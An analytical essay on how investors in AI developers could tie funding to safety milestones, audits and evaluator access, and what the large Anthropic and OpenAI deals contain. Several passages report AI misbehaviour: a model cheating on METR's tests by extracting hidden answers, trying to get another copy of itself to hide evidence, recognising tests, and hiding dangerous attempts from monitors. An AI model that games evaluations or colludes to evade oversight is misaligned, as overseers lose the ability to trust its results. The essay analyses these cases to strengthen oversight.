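| Up to about $60 million | Nothing, because the investor will pay until the deadline anyway |
| About $60 million to $183 million | Only that it has finished the product, and it may delay this news to keep the funding |
| About $183 million to $195 million | That it has finished the product, as soon as this happens, and whether it has a prototype by an interim deadline |
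| Above about $195 million | Nothing, because the investor would refuse even with full information |

The start-up volunteers bad news only when the project costs between $183 million and $195 million a year. It also sets the interim deadline as late as it can while still persuading the investor to begin. At $190 million a year, that deadline falls at almost 18 months, whereas an investor who could see all the progress would stop after about eight months without a prototype.

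In Senkov's model, a start-up offers an interim deadline only when its project is too unattractive to fund without one, so an investor would be wrong to take the deadline as a sign of a confident founder. The most promising start-ups don't offer one because they don't need to. This remains true when the start-up receives part of the profit.

Senkov's main example is PsiQuantum, a company that raised more than $200 million in 2019. It told potential investors it hoped to build a commercially viable quantum computer within five years. Senkov assumes that investors in such a company cannot hire an expert to judge its progress, because experts are scarce or the company refuses access.

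Senkov's example of such a refusal is Theranos, a blood-testing company that restricted investors' access to information about its progress, saying a leak could put the technology at risk. The company fits the rest of the model less well. Senkov assumes that start-ups report truthfully because the legal consequences of inventing evidence are too severe, but Theranos's founder, Elizabeth Holmes, stood trial for fraud.

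An AI developer could give a similar reason for keeping investors' experts away from an unreleased system, and might be sincere, since a leak could help attackers. The model concerns whether a product is finished, not whether it is safe, but a developer could likewise announce only the safety tests its system passes. To prevent this, an investor could ask for the results of a named test on a fixed date, whether good or bad.

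### When safety evidence arrives too late

Staging works best when a cheap early version of a system has the same faults as the expensive final one. The file assistant might be such a case. Before the investor pays for a sales team and enough computing power to serve millions of customers, a prototype can show whether the assistant deletes files without permission.

The test is worth much less if the company has already spent most of the money. In the next table, the total cost stays at $100 million and the false-pass rate stays at 10%. Only the amount the investor pays before the test changes.

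| Paid before the test | Left to pay | Gain from the test |
|---|---|---|
| $20 million | $80 million | $40.8 million |
| $50 million | $50 million | $21 million |
| $80 million | $20 million | $1.2 million |
| $90 million | $10 million | Nothing |

The test in the last row is as accurate as the one in the first, but a system that fails it still has a 4.5% chance of being safe. That chance is worth $18.2 million, so the investor would pay another $10 million to finish the system.

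The developer of a large AI model may face the same problem, because it cannot test the finished model until it has paid for the training. Long-term contracts, such as Anthropic's cloud deals, can make the problem worse by committing money in advance. If a developer has such contracts, an investor who withholds a tranche over one unsafe model could push the whole company into default, even if its other models are profitable.

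Testing a smaller model before paying to train a larger one is a useful check only if the smaller model already shows the danger. A model that cannot yet plan a cyberattack will pass even a carefully designed test for dangerous hacking.

Suppose that half of the unsafe systems in the original example have a flaw that appears only in the larger model. These systems pass the early test 90% of the time, as often as safe ones, while the other unsafe systems pass 10% of the time. The overall false-pass rate is 50%. The project is worth $38.4 million instead of $60.8 million, and a system that passes has only a 44% chance of being safe. Repeating the early test would not solve the problem, because the smaller model does not have the flaw.

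The developer could test the larger model again before release. Suppose $70 million of the second payment is for training the model and the last $10 million is for releasing it. The new test detects both kinds of flaw and, like the original test, passes 90% of safe systems and 10% of unsafe ones. A model that passed the early test but fails this one has about a 92% chance of being unsafe. The remaining 8% chance of earning $400 million is worth almost $32 million, so an investor who cares only about returns would still pay $10 million to release the model.

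That investor would stop if releasing an unsafe model cost the investor more than about $23 million, for example through legal claims that reduced the value of the shares. Without such a cost, the investor could promise not to fund a release after a failed test, but would have a financial reason to waive that condition if the model failed.

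## Can a safety property become a milestone that an outsider can check?

A milestone is useful only if the investor and the company can agree, or a court can decide, whether the company has reached it. Safety promises often fail this test, so the parties leave them out. The result is what economists call an incomplete contract, one that does not settle what should happen in every situation that matters.

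Suppose an investor promises the file-assistant company $10 million if the assistant is "safe", and the two sides always end up in court. A judge who is right a fraction a of the time awards the money for a safe assistant with probability a, and for an unsafe one with probability 1 − a. On average, the founder therefore gains

(2a − 1) × $10 million

by making the assistant safe. That is $6 million if the judge is right 80% of the time, $2 million at 60%, and nothing at 50%, when the judge is only guessing. At 60%, the clause would not persuade the founder to pay for a $3 million repair, and both sides would still have to pay their lawyers.

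Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart argued in 1986 that ownership matters because the owner of an asset decides whatever the contract leaves open. In venture capital, board seats and votes similarly give investors a say in those decisions. An investor who sees an AI assistant delete a folder may be unable to prove in court that the assistant is unsafe, but a director does not need that proof to vote against releasing it.

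### Paying for the measured part of a job

An investor without that power can pay for something narrower that a court can verify, such as a test score. But Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in 1991 that when a worker divides effort between two tasks and the employer can measure only one, a bonus for that task can draw effort away from the other. Teachers whose pay depends on pupils' test scores, for example, may spend less time encouraging curiosity. The employer may do better with a flat wage if the worker would do some of both tasks without a bonus.

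Suppose the milestone test covers some of the assistant's faults and misses others. If engineers spend t days on the first kind and u days on the second, safety improves by 10√t + 10√u points, so each extra day on the same kind of fault helps less than the one before. Without a milestone, the engineers spend 60 days on safety, split equally between the two kinds, and gain about 110 points. If a large payment depends on the test, they spend 100 days, all on faults that it covers, and gain 100 points. The assistant ends up less safe even though they did two-thirds more safety work.

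The investor could reduce the payment that depends on the test, or add a covenant that requires some work on untested faults. In this example, moving two of the 100 days to those faults would raise the gain to about 113 points. The investor could also have the tester choose tasks at random from a wide range, so the company cannot tell which faults it will be paid to fix.

### Three kinds of milestone

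An investor could tie a payment to a test result, a completed procedure or an outsider's judgement. The sample clauses below are for the file assistant.

| | Test result | Completed procedure | Independent judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample clause | "The investor will pay $5 million if version 4.1 deletes files without permission in no more than five of 1,000 runs of the Schedule 2 test, which the named laboratory will run once." | "The investor will pay $5 million if the company completes every assessment in its safety policy of 1 May 2026 before it releases version 4.1." | "The investor will pay $5 million if the assessor named in Schedule 3, after three months with the access listed in Schedule 4, certifies that version 4.1 is unlikely to cause customers serious harm." |
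| What meeting it proves | The assistant rarely failed on those tasks | Staff carried out the steps in the right order | A qualified outsider who saw the listed evidence reached that conclusion |
| How an unsafe system could pass | Luck, or faults outside the test | The assessments miss the fault, or the policy allows release anyway | The assessor misses the fault or shares the founder's assumptions |
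| How the company could game it | Train on similar tasks, or retry until the assistant passes | Write a weak policy, or rush each step | Propose a lenient assessor, or withhold evidence |

An unsafe assistant can pass the test in the sample clause by luck. Suppose the parties regard any failure rate above 0.5% as unsafe. An assistant that fails 0.8% of the time has about a 19% chance of passing with five or fewer failures in 1,000 runs. If the company could submit the best of three tests, the chance would be 47%, which is why the clause allows only one attempt.

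How often the procedure clause passes an unsafe system depends on what the policy requires after a bad result. If the assessments would reveal the fault in half of all unsafe systems and the policy then forbids release, the milestone stops half of them. If managers may release a system despite a bad result, the milestone stops almost none, though the clause would still discourage the founder from skipping the assessments.

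Under the judgement clause, a court only has to decide whether the named assessor signed the certificate after receiving the promised access, not whether the assistant is safe. English courts usually uphold an expert's decision if the contract makes it final, unless there was fraud or the expert answered the wrong question. The parties accept the risk that the assessor is mistaken in return for a clear answer. The assessor can also consider faults that nobody anticipated when writing the contract, such as the assistant leaking passwords.

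### One model, three measurements

Even the result of a numerical test can be disputed. In June 2026, METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tried to measure the "50% time horizon" of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. This is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing.

GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same setup. METR counted it as cheating when the model exploited a bug in the test environment or used a method the task did not allow. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The estimate depended heavily on how METR treated these attempts.

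Suppose an investor had agreed to pay the next tranche only if the model's time horizon was below 24 hours, because the company had not yet built the safeguards a more capable model would need.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval | Would the investor pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | Yes |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | No |
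| Counted as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable | No |

METR did not regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. A clause that named the standard method would settle whether the payment was due, but it would also reward cheating, because a model that cheats more appears less capable under that method and so helps the company stay below the ceiling. The wording of the instructions could also change the result, since METR believes it can affect how often a model cheats.

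METR still judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models in software and research tasks, and did not believe the model could fully automate AI research. It based these judgments on other test scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. An independent assessor could therefore have given the investor an answer without a conclusive test result, but only by relying partly on the developer's own figures.

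METR's work also suggests that investors should not simply pay for fewer incidents. OpenAI had told METR about internal cases in which the model misbehaved, including attempts to get another copy of the model to hide evidence. METR found it somewhat reassuring that OpenAI's monitoring had caught these cases and that the company had reported them. If future models appeared to misbehave much less often, METR could become more worried, because the models might have learned to avoid detection. A company paid for recording fewer incidents could also lower the number by monitoring less.

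### Models that recognise tests

A model that can detect a test may behave better during it than in ordinary use. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about its evaluation environment, and Anthropic's 5.2 models often voiced suspicion that they were being tested. Neither observation proves that the models changed their behaviour to pass, but the possibility makes a good result harder to interpret.

Suppose an assistant deletes files without permission in 1% of ordinary tasks. If it cannot recognise tests, it has about a 7% chance of meeting the sample clause, which allows up to five failures in 1,000 runs. Suppose instead that it recognises 95% of the test tasks and never deletes files without permission in those. Its failure rate in the test drops to 0.05%, and it is almost certain to pass. More runs would not help, because they would only measure the 0.05% more precisely.

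Even without this problem, test results may not carry over to real use, as Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, points out in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). Anka Reuel, a doctoral researcher at Stanford, told NPR that evaluations are less accurate for a system of several interacting agents than for a single model, because more things can affect the result.

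Brundage and colleagues recommend several protections. The company should not see the test questions or train on them without the auditor's consent, and the auditor can plant distinctive data in the questions to find out later whether it did. The auditor should also confirm that the tested system is the one customers use. These steps make it harder to prepare a model for a particular test, but the model may still detect that the situation is artificial. For the file assistant, the investor could base the milestone on a random sample of real customer sessions. That would not be acceptable for a dangerous ability such as planning a cyberattack, because measuring it this way would mean waiting for a real attack.

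### Failures too rare to test for

Better test questions cannot solve the problem of testing for rare catastrophes. Even n independent trials without a failure show with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 3/n.

Suppose customers give the assistant N tasks a year, and the parties want at most p expected catastrophes a year. The failure rate must be below p/N, and proving this would take 3N/p trials, or 3/p years' worth of ordinary use. If the limit is one catastrophe per century, p is 0.01 and the test would need 300 years' worth of tasks. At a billion tasks a year and one cent a trial, the test would cost $3 billion.

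A million trials without a catastrophe would be consistent with a rate of three per million tasks, or 3,000 catastrophes a year at a billion tasks a year. An assistant ten times as dangerous as the parties were willing to accept would pass such a test 99.99% of the time, so paying only if the assistant passed would be almost the same as paying unconditionally.

The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. Running 20 slightly different versions of each of 50 scenarios gives 1,000 results, but they may contain little more information than the 50 scenarios alone.

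Developers can sometimes avoid part of the problem by dividing a catastrophe into steps and testing each one separately. Suppose a catastrophe requires the assistant to attempt something dangerous and a separate monitor to miss it. Three thousand trials of each step without a failure would suggest that each failure rate is below one in 1,000. If the two failures are independent, the combined rate is below one in a million. But an assistant that attempts something dangerous may also try to hide it. If the monitor then misses half of the attempts, the combined rate could be as high as one in 2,000. An investor would therefore need somebody qualified to judge the argument that the failures are independent.

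### What an auditor needs to see

Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of audit, which they call AI Assurance Levels. They say their cost estimates are very uncertain.

| Level | Time and estimated cost | Main access | What the auditor could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: Limited | A few weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Queries to several versions of a model, with safety filters on and off; some internal documents | Abilities that are hard to bring out; gaps between written policy and practice; any deliberate concealment |
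| 2: Moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Some of the model's internal workings; test and training logs; records of decisions; staff interviews | Problems in systems outside the sample; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| 3: High | Several years; several million dollars a year | All models in full; continuous monitoring; authority to examine any decision | Tampering with the monitoring; collusion between several parties |
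| 4: Very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident computing records; unannounced inspections; several independent teams | Evasion methods that the designers had never considered |

For an investor, the important difference is between honest mistakes and deception. Auditors at the first two levels can find mistakes and carelessness, so they may correct a founder who is too optimistic, but they are less likely to catch one who hides evidence. The third level could catch most concealment, but in January 2026 Brundage and colleagues thought it might become feasible in early 2027 at best, and the fourth in late 2027. They recommended the first level for all leading AI systems and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

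The earlier investor, who had $100 million at stake and for whom a good test was worth $2 million, could afford a second-level audit. For an investor paying a $5 million tranche, even a first-level audit would cost 6% to 12% of the tranche.

An accurate audit of one system can also give a misleading picture of the company. Auditors might find that the public file assistant is safe while a large customer uses a version with fewer restrictions. Or the company might connect the audited assistant to a new tool a week after the audit. Brundage and colleagues therefore want audit conclusions to lapse when the facts behind them change. An investor could do the same by making a certificate invalid if the company changes the model, its permissions or its safety filters before payment.

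The contract should also say what happens if the company refuses to provide evidence. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors draw a negative conclusion if a company refuses access without a good reason. A milestone clause could treat such a refusal as a failure to meet the milestone and have an arbitrator quickly decide whether the reason was good.

### Who the auditors are and who pays them

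Few organisations can do this work. Brundage and colleagues estimate that specialist safety evaluators have only a few hundred full-time employees between them. METR had roughly 21 to 50 staff and Apollo Research, which concentrates on deception by AI models, had 15 to 20. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had more than 100 technical staff. Large accounting firms and security testers could supply more people, but many would need to work with AI specialists.

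Philanthropists and the AI companies pay for most of these assessments. Paying an evaluator the same fee whatever it finds removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but the evaluator may still want the next contract or access to the next model. Brundage and colleagues discuss payment by insurers, regulators or an industry-wide levy, but found little evidence on which would work best. An investor could also pay, which would take the fee out of the company's hands, though the company would still decide who gets access to its models.

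An evaluator's access terms affect what it can tell an investor. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI reviewed its report before publication. METR understood informally that OpenAI would check only for confidential information, and METR did not change its conclusions. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. An investor relying on such a report would need the contract to guarantee that the evaluator could deliver it unaltered.

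Anthropic and OpenAI promised stronger access in September 2026. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive "employee-like access". According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report, the researchers have company laptops, office space and internal tools, and Anthropic gave up its right to block their reports. Anthropic can still ask them to remove narrow categories of information, such as customer data, but METR may then say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

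Other evaluators have less freedom. Anthropic sorts evaluators into three tiers, and those in the lowest, including the biosafety non-profit SecureBio, need its permission to publish. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic is paying another evaluator, the consultancy Accenture, directly. Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

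OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the agreements give them less than the employee-level access Sam Altman had promised. Access also depends on whether staff feel free to talk to assessors. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* reports that OpenAI fired three employees in October for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, but OpenAI disputed this.

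These pledges are voluntary, and the companies could narrow the access later. A milestone clause could keep the access in place for as long as the investor's funding depended on it.

### What the Illinois and California laws add

Starting in 2028, Illinois will require large developers to undergo an annual independent audit of whether they comply with the law and have adequate internal controls, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The engrossed bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, defines a large developer as one with more than $500 million in annual revenue that trains models above a certain computing threshold. The auditor may not have a financial interest in the developer or a fee that depends on the result. The developer must publish a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

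An investor could use that report as a procedure milestone at little extra cost, by paying only if the auditor finds no serious departure from the rules. But the rules largely require the developer to write its own safety framework and follow it, so a company with a weak framework could receive a good report. The bill also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but it exempts statements made in good faith and on reasonable grounds, which would protect a founder whose optimism was reasonable but mistaken.

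A California law requires a state agency to set criteria by 2028 for approving "independent verification organizations", according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). The companies they assess may pay them, but the payment can't depend on the result. Developers don't have to hire one, but an investor could require a company to use an approved organisation, which would give both sides a neutral way to choose an assessor.

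A second California law, AB 1405, will create a public register of AI auditors by January 2029. From then on, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), only registered auditors may conduct the audits the law covers, and they may not negotiate for a job with a company while auditing it. SB 813 defines covered audits as those that check controls needed to comply with state law. If AB 1405 uses the same definition, an unregistered auditor could still run a private test for an investor's milestone.

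### Microsoft, OpenAI and the expert panel

For years, Microsoft stood to lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology, under the companies' contract, once OpenAI achieved artificial general intelligence, or AGI (Willison, 2026, *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*). OpenAI's charter defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A court would have struggled to apply that definition, and OpenAI had more to gain than Microsoft from declaring success early.

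The companies then tried a test that a court could measure. The Information reported in December 2024, as cited by Willison, that under a 2023 agreement OpenAI would reach AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. An accountant could help apply that test, but it measured commercial success rather than general intelligence. OpenAI might have met it with a very profitable chatbot but not with a more capable system that it gave away.

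In October 2025, OpenAI announced that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI. The panel could have prevented OpenAI from unilaterally ending Microsoft's rights. The two companies said in February 2026 that the definition of AGI and the process for verifying it had not changed.

The panel now appears to have nothing left to decide. OpenAI (2026) announced in April that its revenue payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a total cap. Microsoft's licence runs through 2032 and is no longer exclusive. Willison and The Verge both conclude that the AGI clause is dead. The announcement does not mention AGI or the panel, so neither company has expressly confirmed this.

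The panel lasted about six months, and no public record appears to show that it ever ruled on a declaration, so the case gives no evidence of how well such a panel decides. It does show that two well-advised companies preferred fixed dates and a cap once they could agree on them. An investor who wants to test a safety claim cannot use a fixed date instead, because the date will arrive whether or not the system is safe.

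### When a regulator decides

Drug companies often tie payments to a regulator's approval, a decision that neither side controls. Investors in Kaplan and Strömberg's sample similarly released money after clinical tests. The two sides can still dispute why a company did not get approval.

One of the largest disputes followed Johnson & Johnson's purchase of Auris Health, a surgical robot maker, in April 2019. Johnson & Johnson paid $3.4 billion and promised up to $2.35 billion more, mostly for reaching US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) milestones. The FDA then changed the type of clearance some of the robots needed. Auris met none of the milestones, and its former shareholders sued, according to Arnold & Porter's *Efforts and Earnouts* (2026).

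Checking whether the FDA had approved the robots did not require a court, but the shareholders argued that Johnson & Johnson had not tried hard enough to win approval. The company had promised "commercially reasonable efforts", and the Delaware courts found that it broke that promise and had also used fraud to persuade Auris to sign, as Potter Anderson's *Johnson & Johnson v. Fortis Advisors LLC* explains.

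In 2024, a lower court awarded the shareholders more than $1 billion. The Delaware Supreme Court upheld most of that decision in January 2026, according to Holmes, Halper and colleagues (2026), in *Delaware Supreme Court’s Earnout Decision Reinforces Primacy of Contract*. It reversed the part concerning the first milestone, which accounted for $300 million of the award. Weinstein, Richter and colleagues, in *Drafting Guidance from Delaware Supreme Court on Earnouts, Efforts Obligations, and Fraud*, report that the Supreme Court rejected the lower court's use of an implied duty of good faith to fill a gap in the contract. The final judgment came nearly seven years after the sale. It was about $811 million, according to Selendy Gay (2026), the law firm that represented the shareholders.

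*Earnout Lessons*, a commentary on the case, concludes that contracts that name a regulatory approval should cover what happens if the regulator changes or abolishes it (*Earnout Lessons from Del. Supreme Court Decision in J&J v. Fortis Advisors* (2026)). The risk is probably greater in AI, where tests and evaluators change faster than medical rules. If an investor promises to pay once a named institute has tested version 4.1, the contract should specify what happens if the institute closes, replaces the test or has no staff available.

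Johnson & Johnson owed the payments and also controlled the work needed to earn them. A venture investor usually leaves the work to the founder, but could still cause the founder to miss a milestone by delaying the money for computing power or refusing to approve an assessor. The contract for a safety milestone therefore needs to state what each side must do to make the test possible, as well as what counts as passing.

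### Releasing money on proof of computing records

One proposal for funding AI safety would take the decision to release money away from people. A third party would hold the money in escrow until the laboratory proved how it had used its computing power with a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method of proving a statement about data without revealing the data. Hardware identifiers and measurements of electricity use would help detect hidden computers. A separate program in a protected computing environment would monitor for forbidden behaviour and could stop payment within milliseconds.

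The idea is meant for philanthropic grants, but an investor could use it to enforce a promise about resources. At OpenAI, reliable records could have shown how much computing power the Superalignment team received, but not whether its research worked. Somebody would also have had to decide which computing jobs counted as safety research, since a company can use the same training run to make a model both safer and more useful.

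The technology is not ready for a large developer. Brundage and colleagues say it is difficult to account for all of a company's computing power. Their second audit level gives auditors records of how the company allocated that power. Only the two highest levels add cryptographic checks on such records, and Brundage and colleagues did not yet consider either level feasible. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried a method that protects both the model and the evaluator's tests, but only on small systems not in commercial use.

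Automatic enforcement can also freeze the money by mistake. Suppose the program checks for violations once a minute and raises a false alarm once in a million checks. Over a year of 525,600 checks, the chance of at least one mistaken freeze would be about 41%. A company that needed the money for wages or cloud bills could default before anyone corrected the error. An appeal process would reduce that danger, but somebody would then have to decide whether the alarm was genuine.

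## What conditions do the large AI financings contain?

The largest investors in AI developers sometimes hold money back until a condition is met. In the deals whose terms are public, the conditions have mostly been new computing capacity, a stock-market listing or a change in the developer's legal structure. None of the public terms appears to make a payment depend on a safety result.

Much of the information about these deals comes from investors and suppliers, because Anthropic and OpenAI were private companies when they signed them. In *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, Cape Fear Advisors counted 999 regulatory filings from January to mid-July 2026 that named Anthropic, none of which Anthropic had written.

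### Amazon and Google in Anthropic

Amazon invested $8 billion in Anthropic in instalments between 2023 and 2025, according to Fortune (2026). Amazon bought convertible notes, some of which have since turned into non-voting preferred shares. It valued the notes and shares together at about $74 billion in its first-quarter *Form 10-Q* (2026).

In April 2026 Amazon bought another $5 billion of Anthropic shares and agreed to make up to $20 billion more available. Accounts differ on the conditions for the additional money. NDTV Profit and Mint's *Explained*, both describing Anthropic's share filing, report that Amazon will provide $15 billion in $5 billion tranches as Anthropic meets computing-capacity milestones. In its April announcement, Amazon mentioned only commercial milestones.

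Amazon's quarterly report describes the terms more precisely. Anthropic could draw nothing at first, and money becomes available as "we reach certain delivery milestones of compute capacity". "We" means Amazon, so the milestones concern what Amazon delivers to Anthropic. Cape Fear Advisors read the passage the same way. Unless the companies changed the terms between April and October, the tranches do not depend on Anthropic's performance, and Amazon can delay payment if it builds its data centres late.

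The arrangement makes commercial sense because Anthropic needs the money when the new capacity arrives and it must start paying for that capacity. Anthropic decides whether to draw the money. If it does, Amazon gets new convertible notes or, now that Anthropic has listed, ordinary shares. The offer expires 30 months after the listing, in about May 2029.

The $20 billion probably fell to $15 billion because Amazon used an option to invest up to $5 billion in a later funding round. Any money it invested that way would reduce the $20 billion. GIC (2026), the Singaporean state fund that helped lead Anthropic's May round, lists $5 billion from Amazon in that round. Newsquawk's *Amazon (AMZN) invested USD 10bln in Anthropic non-voting preferred stock* puts Amazon's second-quarter purchases at $10 billion, which matches $5 billion in April and $5 billion in May. Amazon's total would then be $18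 billion, although NDTV Profit and Mint give $13 billion.

Google's parent company, Alphabet, agreed the terms of its investment in Anthropic in March. NDTV Profit reports that Alphabet could buy up to $10 billion of non-voting shares when Anthropic listed, at the same price as the public. Any such purchase would be deducted from the $20 billion of convertible notes that Anthropic could issue to Alphabet. Catenaa, a less reliable source, reports that Alphabet's full commitment of up to $40 billion depends on Anthropic's performance. "Performance" could mean revenue, computing use or something else.

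### Amazon, SoftBank, Nvidia and Microsoft in OpenAI

Amazon invested $15 billion in OpenAI in early 2026 and promised to invest another $35 billion. It can make the second investment whenever it likes, but must do so once OpenAI meets "specified milestones" or lists in the United States, whichever comes first, subject to other conditions that Amazon does not describe. The Information reported in February that achieving AGI was one possible milestone, but Amazon's filing does not name the milestones.

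The share price is fixed in advance. If OpenAI's shares double in value, Amazon can buy $70 billion of shares for $35 billion. If they halve, Amazon may have to pay $35 billion for shares worth $17.5 billion.

Tying an investment to a stock market listing can make caution more expensive. Sam Altman ruled out a listing in 2026 partly because of safety concerns. If OpenAI has not met the other milestones, that decision delays Amazon's $35 billion investment. Borrowing the same amount for a year at 8% would cost OpenAI $2.8 billion. The agreement also ends if Amazon has not invested the money by the end of 2028.

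In April 2025, the Japanese technology investor SoftBank announced that it and its co-investors would provide OpenAI with up to $40 billion, but only $20 billion if OpenAI failed to restructure by the end of the year. OpenAI wanted to replace a structure that capped investors' profits with one that gave them ordinary shares. It completed the change in October, and SoftBank paid the rest of its commitment in December.

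Public officials asked for the safety terms in the restructuring. The attorneys general of Delaware and California could have challenged the plan because a non-profit controlled OpenAI. Before agreeing not to object, they obtained commitments that the new company's directors would consider only its mission, not shareholders' profits, when deciding safety and security questions. A safety committee also kept the power to halt a release. OpenAI had a strong reason to accept because $20 billion was at stake.

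Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train AI models, tied its planned investment in OpenAI to computing capacity. In September 2025 it announced a letter of intent to invest up to $100 billion in stages, as OpenAI put each of a planned ten gigawatts of Nvidia systems into use. The letter was not binding. Nvidia later agreed to invest $30 billion in OpenAI's February 2026 funding round.

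Microsoft committed about $13 billion over several years. Its former AGI clause, described earlier, did not create a tranche, because reaching AGI would not have released any money.

| Deal | Amount | Condition | Who decides whether it is met | Safety element |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon in Anthropic, 2023–25 | $8 billion | Paid in instalments; no public triggers | Not public | None public |
| Amazon in Anthropic, April 2026 | $5 billion at once; up to $20 billion later | Amazon delivers computing capacity | Not public | None public |
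| Google in Anthropic | Up to $10 billion of shares | Anthropic lists | Google chooses whether to buy | None public |
| Amazon in OpenAI | $15 billion at once; $35 billion later | Unnamed milestones or a US listing | Not public for the milestones; anyone can see a listing | None public, though the milestones are secret |
| SoftBank and co-investors in OpenAI, 2025 | Up to $40 billion | OpenAI restructures; otherwise the total is $20 billion | In practice, the two attorneys general could have blocked it | Indirect, through the officials' terms |
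| Nvidia in OpenAI, 2025 plan | Up to $100 billion | OpenAI deploys each gigawatt | Not public; the letter was not binding | None public |
| Microsoft in OpenAI | About $13 billion | AGI would have ended some of Microsoft's rights | OpenAI's board at first, later an expert panel | None |

Most of these conditions are easy to verify, such as a gigawatt of capacity or a Nasdaq listing. But a capacity milestone releases money for larger systems whether or not the existing ones are safe. An investor could require both new capacity and a passed safety test before paying, but no public term in these deals requires both.

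### What unpublished contracts might contain

Some of these contracts could still contain an undisclosed safety condition, perhaps attached to a single tranche. Companies have considerable discretion over which deals they describe in filings and how much they reveal, even when the deals are large. According to Cape Fear Advisors, the chip maker Broadcom guaranteed $29 billion of debt and described the beneficiary in its filing as "a customer", although its press release named Anthropic. The computing company CoreWeave announced a contract with Anthropic reportedly worth about $6.8 billion but did not mention Anthropic in its 2026 filings. SEC staff asked SpaceX whether it had considered publishing its computing agreement with Anthropic.

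There is also some reason to think that no such clause exists. Anthropic and OpenAI both advertise their safety work and would probably want customers and regulators to know if an investor had made its funding depend on that work. The investor might want the credit too. This isn't proof, because the parties might prefer to keep a safety test secret so that a failure would not become public.

An investor could also protect itself with information rights instead of milestones. For instance, a clause giving Amazon early access to safety reports would not appear in a list of payment conditions. Amazon has neither a seat nor an observer on Anthropic's board, so it lacks one common way to get such information.

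### Who controls Anthropic

Anthropic has raised a very large sum from Amazon but given it little formal power. NDTV Profit reports that Amazon's stake cannot exceed 12% and carries no votes. Anthropic created Class N shares for business partners such as Amazon. These shares have the same economic rights as ordinary Class A shares but generally no vote.

Each Class A share carries one vote, but Class A holders have only 49.9% of the votes on general shareholder matters. The seven co-founders control the other 50.1% through a company called Founder LLC, where each founder still at Anthropic has one vote, as Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* explains. Four founders can therefore decide how to cast a majority of Anthropic's votes on these matters.

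The Long-Term Benefit Trust, not these votes, determines who holds most of Anthropic's board seats, according to the company's *Form S-1* (2026). The trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic, and they elect and can remove a majority of its directors. They cannot dismiss the chief executive themselves, but they can replace directors who refuse to, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* describes.

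The Trust is less independent of the founders than this suggests. Mowshowitz says the founders and employees can overrule it together, and he expects the founders to run Anthropic as long as enough of them stay. He thinks the Trust is a good governance body but was not designed for AI safety. Anthropic's board has a separate safety and risk committee. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, its members at the time of the filing were Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official.

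Because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, the law also requires its directors to balance shareholders' financial interests with the interests of people the company affects and with its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. They can therefore defend a costly delay without showing that it will eventually raise profits.

### Protection from investors, or one check fewer?

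Supporters of this structure can point to OpenAI, whose board dismissed Altman in November 2023, saying it had lost confidence in him. He returned five days later, after pressure from Microsoft, venture capitalists and employees who owned shares, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board. Time's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* reports that Anthropic's investors and customers asked the weekend after the dismissal whether the same thing could happen there, and that the company's general counsel told them it could not.

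OpenAI's directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman, but the company needed its investors' money and its employees' work. Anthropic's share classes protect it against investors' votes, but not against the pressure that comes from needing investors' money and employees' work. Anthropic's employees also own shares, so a safety decision that cut the share price would cost them money.

The case against the structure is that investors are sometimes right about safety. Shareholder activists spent years raising children's safety at Meta's annual meetings, and the company resisted them. In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about children's safety, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. Mark Zuckerberg controls most of Meta's votes, so other shareholders could not overrule him. Anthropic's shareholders would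 be in much the same position if they disagreed with its founders' judgment that a model was safe.

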